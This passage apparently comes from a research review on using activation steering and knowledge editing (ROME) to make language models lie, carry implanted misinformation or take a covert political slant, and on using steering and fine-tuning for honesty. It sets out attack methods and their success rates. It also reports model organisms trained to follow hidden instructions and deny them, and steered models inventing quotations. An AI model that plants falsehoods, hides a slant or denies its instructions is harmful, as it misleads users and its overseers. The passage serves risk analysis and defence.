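Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. She took the difference between the two copies' average activations as a dishonesty direction. Probes distinguished the copies almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. When she reworded the questions, the direction's AUC fell to between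 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing. Probes could also distinguish two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, which shows that fine-tuning itself leaves detectable traces, although that difference lay mostly along another direction.

Zolfaghari then added the dishonesty direction to the honest copies. In a pilot that used the same strength for every model, the effects were negligible or inconsistent. She then scaled the strength to the typical size of each model's activations and asked 60 questions at each setting. In six of the seven runs, the rate of wrong answers differed by 2 to 5 percentage points between the strongest push towards dishonesty and the strongest push away from it. The sampling error on each rate was about 6.5 points.

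The seventh run, on Llama 3.1 8B, produced a larger but misleading effect. Steering the model towards dishonesty raised the measured rate of wrong answers from 53 to 80 per cent, but steering it equally strongly towards honesty raised the rate to 78 per cent. Most of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected for this model were meaningless repetition. The scoring method classed answers by whether they resembled a correct or an incorrect reference answer, so it counted even meaningless text as right or wrong. She draws no causal conclusion from the experiment.

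These failures are compatible with Marks and Tegmark's success in steering along a truth direction. Their model only had to label a given sentence true or false, so a shift along one direction could change the result. A model answering an open question has to produce a particular falsehood, and a general direction for falsehood does not specify which one. Beaglehole and colleagues add that a good detector may steer poorly because two groups of activations can be easy to separate along one direction, while turning one group into the other requires a shift along a different direction. They consider it an open puzzle that good detectors often steer well anyway.

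Current evidence does not show that steering reliably makes a normally prompted model lie. Steering can make a model adopt a character who says false things, and it can make a model lie more consistently when told to lie. If a paper reports only a rise in wrong answers, steering may have damaged the model rather than made it lie, so readers need to see the outputs to judge how useful the method would be to an attacker.

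### Writing a false fact into the weights

Knowledge editing avoids one of steering's difficulties, because the attacker chooses the falsehood in advance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, describe an edit as

e = (s, r, o, o*)

where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o* the new one. Their main example is (vaccines, contain, antigens, microchips). If the edit succeeds, the model answers "microchips" when someone asks what vaccines contain.

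The experiments tested three methods. ROME, the only one that relies on interpretability, locates a layer that stores the fact to be changed. It treats part of that layer as a lookup table in which the fact's subject is the key, and writes a new entry under that key. The second method is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one layer. The third, in-context editing, puts the false statement in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who downloads the model does not receive the falsehood.

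Chen and colleagues used three scores. Efficacy is the share of direct questions that produce the false answer. Generalisation uses a rewording, such as "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?" Portability tests whether the edit carries over to something it implies, for instance when the question calls vaccines "immunizations". The researchers compared popular misinformation with specialist falsehoods, such as the claim that osteoblasts (cells that build bone) impede myelination, the process that insulates nerve fibres. The results for ROME, in per cent, were:

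| Model | Popular: efficacy | Popular: generalisation | Popular: portability | Specialist: efficacy | Specialist: generalisation | Specialist: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

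The edits caused most of these false answers. Before editing, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to only 1 per cent of the direct questions about popular misinformation. But the success rate depended heavily on the model, and in four of the five it dropped by at least 19 percentage points when the question about a popular falsehood was reworded. Specialist falsehoods were slightly easier to insert than popular ones in Alpaca and Vicuna, but they were much less portable in every model.

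Fine-tuning had an efficacy of 88 per cent for popular misinformation on Llama3-8b but only 29 per cent on one of the Mistral models. In-context editing was the most effective method overall, at 76 to 99 per cent.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this result in *EditRisk-Bench*, using other false facts and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After editing with ROME, the models gave the false answer to 87 to 99 per cent of direct questions, compared with 21 to 24 per cent before. Portability, the success rate on related questions, was 54 to 58 per cent. In both studies, ROME usually changed the answer to the targeted question but changed the answers to related questions much less often.

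The gap widens when a question requires several facts. If an edit makes a model say that the Louvre is in Rome, the model should also say that the Louvre is in Italy. On questions that combined facts, the editing method ROME raised the share of answers consistent with the edit from 16 to 21 per cent in Llama3-8B, from 22 to 24 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 17 to 18 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The scoring was generous, because a model needed to answer only one of several wordings correctly. An auditor could therefore expose many edits with follow-up questions, but would first have to suspect that a specific fact had been edited.

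Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Believe It or Not* by measuring "belief depth", which includes how far an implanted fact carries over to related contexts. Neither prompting nor editing based on a model's internal mechanisms implanted facts deeply. Training on many artificial documents that supported the fact often did, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

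An edited model may not be honestly mistaken. Some edited models would answer consistently enough to pass Ren and colleagues' honesty test, but others would answer "microchips" to one wording of a question and "antigens" to another. A model that does this isn't lying, but it doesn't hold a stable false belief either. It has learned to give a wrong answer to certain questions, which may be enough for a propagandist if those are the questions most readers ask.

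### Biased sentences and side effects

Chen and colleagues also used edits to insert demographic bias. One edit changed the gender of a "poor performer in math" from unknown to female. The test described a girl and a boy joining a mathematics class, without saying which was the poor performer, and asked for the poor performer's gender. After ROME edits of this kind, the five models gave the biased answer to 88 to 96 per cent of direct questions, up from 12 to 76 per cent before. They gave it to 24 to 84 per cent of reworded questions after editing. Edits about race succeeded on at least 81 per cent of direct questions and 85 per cent of reworded ones.

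After ROME inserted one biased sentence about gender into Llama3-8b, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues call the effect on fairness catastrophic. However, they score any answer that names a person or group as biased and "unknown" as unbiased. An edit that made the model guess instead of answering "unknown" would therefore raise the bias score in every category, even if it had not spread a stereotype. Distinguishing guessing from stereotyping would require checking whether the extra answers favoured the stereotyped group.

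Chen and colleagues examined whether users would notice an edit by giving Llama3-8b four tests of general knowledge and reasoning before and after editing. After ROME edits that inserted misinformation, scores on the two knowledge tests fell from 62.4 to 61.1 per cent and from 35.8 to 35.2 per cent, while scores on the two reasoning tests barely changed. Edits that corrected errors had similarly small effects, so these scores could not be used to tell a malicious edit from a helpful one.

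General benchmarks can show that an edit has not broken a model, but an edit that passes them can still change many answers it was meant to leave alone. Mao and colleagues measured locality, the share of answers that stay the same among those an edit should not affect, and found that it was only 41 to 50 per cent with ROME. Benchmarks may miss these changes because their questions are less closely related to the edited facts than the locality questions are.

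Mao and colleagues also repeated the four general tests and reported little change. However, their figures for bias edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they are not independent confirmation. Mao and colleagues also found that a trained classifier could recognise ROME edits in an older model with high accuracy, but it did not generalise well to editing methods missing from its training examples.

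### Larger models and medical claims

Chen and colleagues edited only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and named larger models as their next step. Mao and colleagues tested the much larger GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but supplied the false facts through the prompt. They reported that up to 70 per cent of these models' answers to multi-step questions were consistent with those facts. This shows that capable models reason well from false premises, but not whether editing such a model's weights with ROME would work as well.

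Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are easier to steer. UC San Diego quotes the *Science* team as saying that newer and larger models were more steerable. But McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B could correct itself after steering had pushed it off topic, for instance towards body positions during a mathematics question. They did not test steering towards harmful content, so models may not resist induced falsehoods in the same way.

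An edited model may also pass its falsehoods to other models. *Position* (2025), a survey of the risks of knowledge editing, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to be more persuasive, inserted false facts into them and let them converse with unaltered models. The falsehoods spread more successfully as the conversations went on.

Medical misinformation appears in these experiments mainly as popular rumour, such as microchips in vaccines or boiled garlic water as a cure for COVID-19. Chen and colleagues included medicine among their specialist subjects, but their main results combine it with chemistry, biology, geology and physics, so they give no separate success rate for medical falsehoods such as a false drug interaction. The low portability of specialist edits may limit the harm. For example, a model edited to misstate a drug's effects under its generic name might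 still describe them correctly under its brand name.

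## Laboratory experiments that shift a model's political slant

The result of an experiment on political slant depends on how the researchers define left, right and neutral, because they can't check each answer against a fact as they can in an experiment on induced falsehood.

### How researchers measure slant

The simplest measure of political slant uses pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning opinions on the same topic, such as those in the public collection TwinViews-13k. The score is the share of pairs in which a model chooses the left-leaning opinion. A model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent, the same as a neutral model, if the left-leaning opinion came first in half the pairs. Wording also matters, since a model may choose a mild opinion over an extreme one because it is mild.

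The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. It scores them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) points out that a model that chooses answers only by their position in the list scores near the centre once researchers average over reversed answer orders. A small model with a central score may therefore have no consistent politics. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used the test in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* but concede that it is Western-centric and that forced choices may not reflect how a model normally behaves.

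Other researchers rate text that the model writes freely, which is closer to ordinary use. The judge is usually another language model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Its ratings matched GPT-5's on 92 per cent of a sample, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent.

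Agreement between judges does not establish which criteria they should use. Llama 4 scored 66 per cent for even-handedness, while the other five models scored between 89 and 97 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges also differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

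Researchers can also measure political slant by asking users whether they see it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. This method is poorly suited to finding covert slant because it measures what people notice.

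### Definitions of neutrality since 2025

AI companies have defined neutrality mainly by how a model treats its users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a question when the user did not ask for that, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, from neutral to emotionally charged. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, but even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero. Anthropic asks for equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing views.

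President Trump signed an executive order on political bias in AI models in July 2025, and in December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave federal agencies instructions for applying it. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A separate principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully. Vendors seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the principles to that department's purchasing.

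A vendor who secretly added a partisan steering vector would clearly break the government's rule. The rule is less clear about accidental slant, and it does not cover an anonymous person who uploads an altered model for anyone to download.

### Finding a political direction and steering with it

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tried to determine whether models represent political outlook in general or have only memorised facts about particular politicians. They prompted three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters to write statements in the voice of 552 US politicians, and recorded the output of every attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. They then trained a probe on each head's output to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score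 from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The best probe in each model ranked politicians it had not been trained on, and its rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with their actual scores. For probes trained on shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. The prompts contained little except a name, so the probes could still have been detecting scores the model had memorised. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for statements by 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with politically balanced panels' ratings of the outlets' slant, which is good evidence of a general left–right direction.

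Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding the probes' directions to the activations at several strengths while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays for slant, and its ratings of a sample closely matched the average ratings of ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans). The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models, so steering moved the average essay in the intended direction but left the slant of any single essay hard to predict. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on events after Llama 2's training data ended, including a 2023 strike by car workers, so a slanted model could apply its slant to new events.

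Tam used tweets instead of votes because a voting record does not show how partisans talk. Her probe separated the two parties' tweets well, with an AUC of 0.945, but when she asked the same model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many tweets carry no partisan signal and the model has to guess, but Tam concludes that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show.

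She then steered the model's activations left or right while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. Some completions reversed their stance. The prompt "Medicare for All would", about a proposal for universal public health insurance, produced a promise of fairer and more effective care when she steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when she steered right. Other completions kept their stance but changed tone. Both versions of a text on repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical associations. Senator Bernie Sanders was described as "a champion of the working class" in one version and "the radical left" in the other.

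Steering also made the model invent quotations from real people. At the weakest steering strength Tam tested, the model attributed a prediction of a "massive tax increase" to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. In other outputs it attributed statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious diseases institute. Tam could find no source for the statements. The model tended to quote people whose known politics matched the direction of steering, which makes the quotations more believable.

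Steering small models along a dishonesty direction failed to produce specific, plausible falsehoods like these. But these were a by-product, and it is unclear how many the partisan steering caused. Tam's published examples do not include the model's unsteered completions, and one completion from which she had removed the partisan direction also carried an invented newspaper byline. The model may tend to imitate news articles when it completes an unfinished sentence, even without steering.

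Tam illustrates the patterns with examples but does not count how often each occurred, and some of the examples are failures. In one about enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, leftward steering produced an invented quotation from Obama opposing the idea, while rightward steering produced a defence of its constitutionality. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which a steering vector worked on some inputs but failed or even had the opposite effect on others.

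Steering along the partisan direction also changed the model's answers to some questions with no explicit political content. When asked for good places to move to in the United States, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under leftward steering, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, under rightward steering. Its recommendations for cars and home energy did not become slanted. An auditor who asked only about policy would miss some of the effect.

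### Removing the direction

In Tam's experiment, deleting a single direction associated with partisanship made only some of the model's text neutral, which suggests that the direction didn't carry all of the model's partisanship. The model described Sanders in a bland biographical sentence, and its completion about the minimum wage was roughly neutral. But its completion about Medicare for All called the policy a step back for patient care, which is a conservative framing, and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

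Tam's three explanations (slant spread through the weights, other partisan dimensions, and a signal that re-emerges in later layers) could all be true. The first would mean the model has a general leftward lean, learned from the training text or from the people who rated its answers. That lean cannot explain why the Medicare for All completion leaned right, so at least one of the other two probably contributed.

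Slanting a model is easier than neutralising it, because slanting requires only a visible shift in one direction. Neutralising a model requires finding everything that contributes to its slant and then showing, by some disputed measure, that none is left.

### Other dimensions and other countries

A single left–right axis can also mix up distinct ideas. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give the example of France's National Front, which people commonly call far right although it supports some left-leaning economic policies. They separated four dimensions:

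| Dimension | Left-leaning pole | Right-leaning pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority pointed in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a late layer, their similarity was −0.17. Steering towards economic equality early in the network might therefore also push the model towards authority. Vectors for separate dimensions also worked better than a single left–right vector for recognising unfamiliar political statements. Hu and colleagues give only illustrative examples of steering, such as making Mistral 7B more critical or more supportive of inherited wealth.

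A model's political behaviour may not all depend on one representation. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions based on lawmakers' voting scores, as Kim and colleagues had done. The directions transferred well to detecting political bias, but less well to simulating how people vote.

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models in 14 languages, with 11 phrasings of the instructions. Larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers than smaller ones in the same family, and English usually drew the most left-libertarian answers. Turkish answers from the smaller Aya Expanse model fell in the authoritarian right quadrant. In the larger Aya Expanse model, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis. Balancing a model's answers in English may therefore not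 balance them in Turkish.

Their steering experiment was much narrower and covered only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. They built the vectors from English texts labelled liberal or conservative. In English, steering shifted the model's position in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings. The same vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but often made many answers unusable. At one strength, steering Turkish answers towards the liberal side raised the average number of unusable answers on the 62-question test from fewer than 1 to about 33. Much of the test therefore did not count towards the measured position, and users would notice a model that failed to answer so often.

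All these steering experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tam cautions that larger models may spread partisanship over more layers or be harder to steer. Most of the directions also come from US politics. Nourji (2026) has begun to test whether models represent left and right in the European Parliament similarly, but Kim and colleagues doubt that a single left-right line would describe the politics of less polarised countries well.

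### Political side effects of other steering

Steering can also change a model's politics unintentionally. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (*SteeringSafety*, 2026) measured such side effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared five steering methods, which differ in how they calculate a direction and where they apply or remove it. They steered each model to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less demographic bias, and then tested it on 18 sets of questions.

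The questions covered nine areas of safety:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit demographic bias, or reliance on stereotypes
- explicit demographic bias, or agreement with toxic statements
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text supplied to the model
- extrinsic hallucination, which makes unsupported claims
- social behaviour, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily
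- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes resisting common misconceptions
- normative judgement, which combines moral dilemmas with political views

Write y for a model's score on one set of questions before steering and y′ for its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. Siu and colleagues define

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the behaviour they steered

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over everything else

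Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the steering achieved. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent closes half the gap to a perfect score, so it counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the typical size of the side effects. If four other scores changed by +6, −8, 0 and 0 percentage points, entanglement would be √((6² + 8² + 0² + 0²)/4), or 5 points. Squaring removes the sign, so a beneficial side effect counts as much as a harmful one of the same size.

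| Aim of the steering | Effectiveness | Examples of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | Above 50 per cent in Llama and Qwen with the two best methods | More sycophancy; moral judgement worse by up to 26 per cent |
| Reduce hallucination | Varied widely by model and method | Political answers moved left or right |
| Reduce demographic bias | Below 20 per cent | Hallucination rates changed unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen |

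Steering hardly affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2 per cent. Social behaviour and normative judgement changed most, by more than 10 per cent in Llama and about 5 per cent in the other two models. A developer who tested only a steered model's reasoning would see little sign of these changes.

Siu and colleagues used TwinViews-13k to measure how far steering moved each model's political views from their starting point. The effect of steering against hallucination ranged from a 25 per cent shift to the right to a 28 per cent shift to the left. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right, although both hallucinated less.

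Those figures are the extremes across many combinations of model, method and target, so a typical shift is smaller. Some of the rightward movement may also be noise. If a model that sides with the left in 75 per cent of pairs starts answering at random, it will drift towards 50 per cent, which looks like a move to the right. Randomness cannot explain a leftward shift in a model that already leaned left, and the stable reasoning scores suggest that steering did not generally break the models.

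The political shifts were largest when Siu and colleagues switched off a filter that rejects settings that disturb a model's ordinary output too much. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target problem usually reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. In Llama, this selective steering against intrinsic hallucination still weakened refusals, increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgement. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models pack many concepts into the same activations, so changing one changes others, but they did not test this.

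### Consequences for a publication norm

Kim et al. and Gurgurov et al. both warn that others could use their methods to slant a model covertly, and both released their code. Kim et al. argue that openness lets other researchers monitor the technology. People applying a publication norm would easily recognise such papers as relevant, because the experiments shift a model's politics on purpose.

A norm that covered only those papers would miss methods for reducing hallucination, which conscientious developers are more likely to adopt. A developer could apply one, confirm that the model made fewer errors, and release the model without knowing that its political answers had shifted. The impact statement in *SteeringSafety* says that removing refusals poses no more danger than earlier work did, but it too omits the political shifts that the study found.

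Withholding such methods would be a poor response. They offer little to a propagandist, who could not predict which way a given model would shift and can steer its politics directly instead. Most of the harm would come from developers not knowing about the side effect, so they need more information. Researchers could report how their method changes a model's answers to political questions, using more than one measure because each is open to dispute. Developers would still have to repeat the test on their own model and in its users' languages, since a result for Llama in English may not hold for Gemma or in Turkish.

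## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and defensive uses

A person can make a language model mislead its readers without interpretability research, by instructing it to lie or favour one party, or by fine-tuning it on examples of the text they want. Under the marginal-risk framework, a paper on steering or editing adds to the danger only if its method does something better, or with fewer resources, than prompting and fine-tuning. The paper's value to defenders depends on the same comparison, since a developer who can make a model honest with a better prompt gains little from an honesty vector.

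### How well each method works

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well different methods make a model's text express a chosen concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better than steering. AxBench did not test lying, but in another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to give false answers in two ways. One was ordinary training on example answers, and the other also trained the model's activations to line up with a dishonesty direction. Both worked better than steering with that direction, so an attacker who could fine-tune the model would have had little use for steering. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, on most of the models they tested, putting a false statement in the prompt worked at least as well as knowledge editing, which changes the model's weights.

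Fine-tuning can even produce its own equivalent of a steering vector. In contrastive weight steering, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then add the difference between the copies to the original weights:

W′ = W + a(W⁺ − W⁻)

A model altered by contrastive weight steering gave "evil" answers to 90 per cent of a set of ethical multiple-choice questions and still scored 70 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. Activation steering produced answers that did not match the model's written reasoning more often than weight steering did. Because contrastive weight steering does not use the model's activations, a norm that restricted only work on activations would not cover it.

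Steering sometimes works better than fine-tuning. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) compared it with fine-tuning towards the same honest and dishonest targets, and steering raised honesty more in both models they compared. They had tuned the steering carefully, however, and the results of such comparisons depend partly on how much effort goes into each method. None of these studies covers political slant. The nearest evidence is from Hall and his coauthors, who found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, which suggests that prompting would also compare well with steering there.

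### Vectors that push the wrong way

An average effect can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about its personality, ethics and political attitudes. For each question they measured

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the intended behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. Steering succeeds on a question if it raises m. On average it did, but for about a third of the questions it lowered m, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between sets. Lowering m does not always change the answer. If m falls from 4 to 3, the model still prefers y⁺, though less strongly.

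Two properties of the activations predicted where steering would work. The first was how consistently the difference between the activations for y⁺ and y⁻ pointed the same way across questions. The more the differences varied in direction, the less well their average represented the behaviour. The second was how cleanly the two groups of activations separated along the steering direction.

Researchers disagree about whether better examples would make steering vectors reliable. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how a model represents the behaviour, so better training data cannot remove it. Researchers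 who steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty in 2026 instead blame badly chosen examples and layers for much of steering's poor record. Both could be right, because Braun and colleagues varied the format of the prompts more than their content and tested only one layer of one older model.

A vector's label can also be wrong. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for traits of an AI agent, such as persistence and deference to the user. All five, including the one for deference, mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52.

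Reversing a vector also does not reliably reverse its effect. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered models along a persona vector, a direction representing a character trait, while the models decided how much of 100 dollars to share. Steering towards altruism made the models more generous, but steering away from it had weaker and less consistent effects, and steering strongly away made some offers larger. A published honesty vector may therefore be a poor tool for inducing dishonesty, even though reversing it only requires changing its sign.

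These failures matter more to some attackers than to others. A propagandist who wants a chatbot to lean right on average over thousands of conversations can tolerate many that lean left. Someone who wants a model to misreport one candidate's record needs that answer to be wrong every time, and would do better with an edit or a prompt. Attackers can also test a vector privately and use it only on topics where it works, so an average failure rate overstates how often they would fail.

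### Cost, stealth and persistence

Steering and editing could still add to the danger if they are cheaper, harder to notice or more lasting than their rivals.

| Method | What the misuser needs | Does the change travel with the weights? | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few sentences | No, though a model's files can include a default instruction | The instruction itself |
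| Fine-tuning | Examples and computing power | Yes | Differences from the original weights |
| Steering | Contrasting examples and access to activations | Only if the misuser stores the shift in the weights | Extra code, or an added bias term |
| Knowledge editing | The false fact and access to the weights | Yes | Differences from the original weights, concentrated in a few layers |

Prompting is the cheapest method. When someone runs a chatbot on their own website, the prompt is also well hidden because visitors see only the answers, so steering adds little. Steering might help a misuser on a rented platform whose operator reads customers' instructions, but only if the platform also lets customers alter the model's activations.

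The argument that steering adds risk beyond prompting is stronger when someone uploads an altered model for strangers to download. Anyone who opens the files can read a default instruction to lie, but a shifted bias term is only a list of numbers. Fine-tuning also hides the change, so steering's remaining advantage is that it usually takes less data and computing time. Beaglehole and colleagues' method, for example, needs very few labelled prompts. The saving is modest, and it shrinks as AI agents get better at writing training examples.

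Editing has a clearer use, because it can plant one falsehood while barely changing a model's scores on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning a single layer can do something similar, though it was erratic in Chen and colleagues' tests. The comparisons above measure how strongly each method changes a model, not how easily users or platforms notice, so the claim that interpretability tools are stealthier remains an inference from how they work. Any stealth may also be temporary, since researchers have begun to study whether a model can learn to detect when someone has altered its activations and to name the concept they added.

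### Training and steering models to be honest

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. The researchers used 32 model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a fault so that it can be studied. The best single remedy was fine-tuning the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception, which raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding certain prompts to the fine-tuning raised it to 65 per cent. Steering with honesty vectors was less effective than fine-tuning alone.

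Probes for truth also did worse than simple techniques at detecting lies. Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false gave an AUC of 0.82, and the best method, asking a copy of the model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. For the developers of these models, interpretability tools therefore offered less than methods that need no access to activations.

The gains from fine-tuning may be inflated. Some of the models had learned to follow a hidden instruction and deny it. Later work found that honesty training often makes such a model stop following the instruction while claiming that it still does. A grader would count that false confession as honest. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found another drawback in a related technique that trains a model to admit its lies. The training conversations contain a lie half the time, followed by a question about whether the model lied. The trained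 model makes more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training.

In the Anthropic study, the researchers also accidentally shared a dataset that could be used to train a model to lie. They had linked to a file that was meant to contain honesty training data, and later noticed that every response in it was dishonest. They corrected the link and believe their experiments used the right file. The added risk was probably slight, because dishonest answers are easy to write or generate, but the episode shows how similar the materials for training honesty and dishonesty are.

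Steering did much better in 2026. Researchers working with Llama 3.3 70B took activations from honest and dishonest responses and fitted a classifier, which gave them a direction, v̂, and a boundary, b, between the two groups. Ordinary steering pushes every token along the direction. Their gentler method first measures how far a token's activations lie along it, p = h·v̂, and intervenes only if p falls on the dishonest side of the boundary:

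h′ = h + a(b − p)v̂, if p < b

The further a token lies on the dishonest side of the boundary, the more it moves. If the boundary is b = 3, the token's position is p = 1 and the multiplier is a = 2, the token moves by 4 and ends at 5, as far on the honest side as it was on the dishonest side. A variant moves every token on the dishonest side to a fixed target on the honest side.

The researchers tested the methods on MASK, an honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests.

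| Steering method | Honesty on MASK (per cent) | How often the judge preferred the steered answer (per cent; 50 means no loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 50 |
| Push every token equally | 77.1 | about 9 |
| Move dishonest tokens to a fixed target | 81.2 | about 9 |
| Move dishonest tokens in proportion to p | 75.5 | about 42 |

The highest honesty score came with a heavy loss of quality. In this model, many tokens in ordinary answers lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the fixed-target method moved them even though nothing was wrong with them. The proportional method scored about six points lower on honesty but avoided most of the loss of quality, so it is better evidence that steering is useful. These scores cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 65 per cent, because that figure is an average across models with many kinds of trained dishonesty.

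The same direction also worked on models that had since been altered. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it misbehave broadly and lowered its honesty on MASK to 46.2 per cent. Steering with the original model's direction raised honesty to 79.4 per cent. In another test, an AI investigator looked for behaviour that developers had trained models to hide. It succeeded 83 to 91 per cent of the time with the honesty vector and 42 to 44 per cent without steering. A platform could compute a vector from a trusted original and use it when questioning suspicious copies. By the same logic, a harmful vector for a popular model might also work on the many models derived from it, though the experiments did not test that.

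Góral and colleagues improved honesty by spreading the push over a model's layers. The strength at layer ℓ follows a bell curve,

a(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

so it peaks at layer μ and fades on either side at a rate that depends on σ. On MASK, this beat both no steering and steering at a single layer in six of seven models. In per cent:

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Spread over layers |
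|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering towards honesty at one layer made both Qwen models less honest, so a developer who applied a published vector without testing it could do harm. The highest honesty rate in the table, for Mistral, was only about 41 per cent. The figures may slightly overstate the benefit of steering, because Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of the benchmark and reported results for all of it, including that quarter.

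### Unrelated vectors with the same effect

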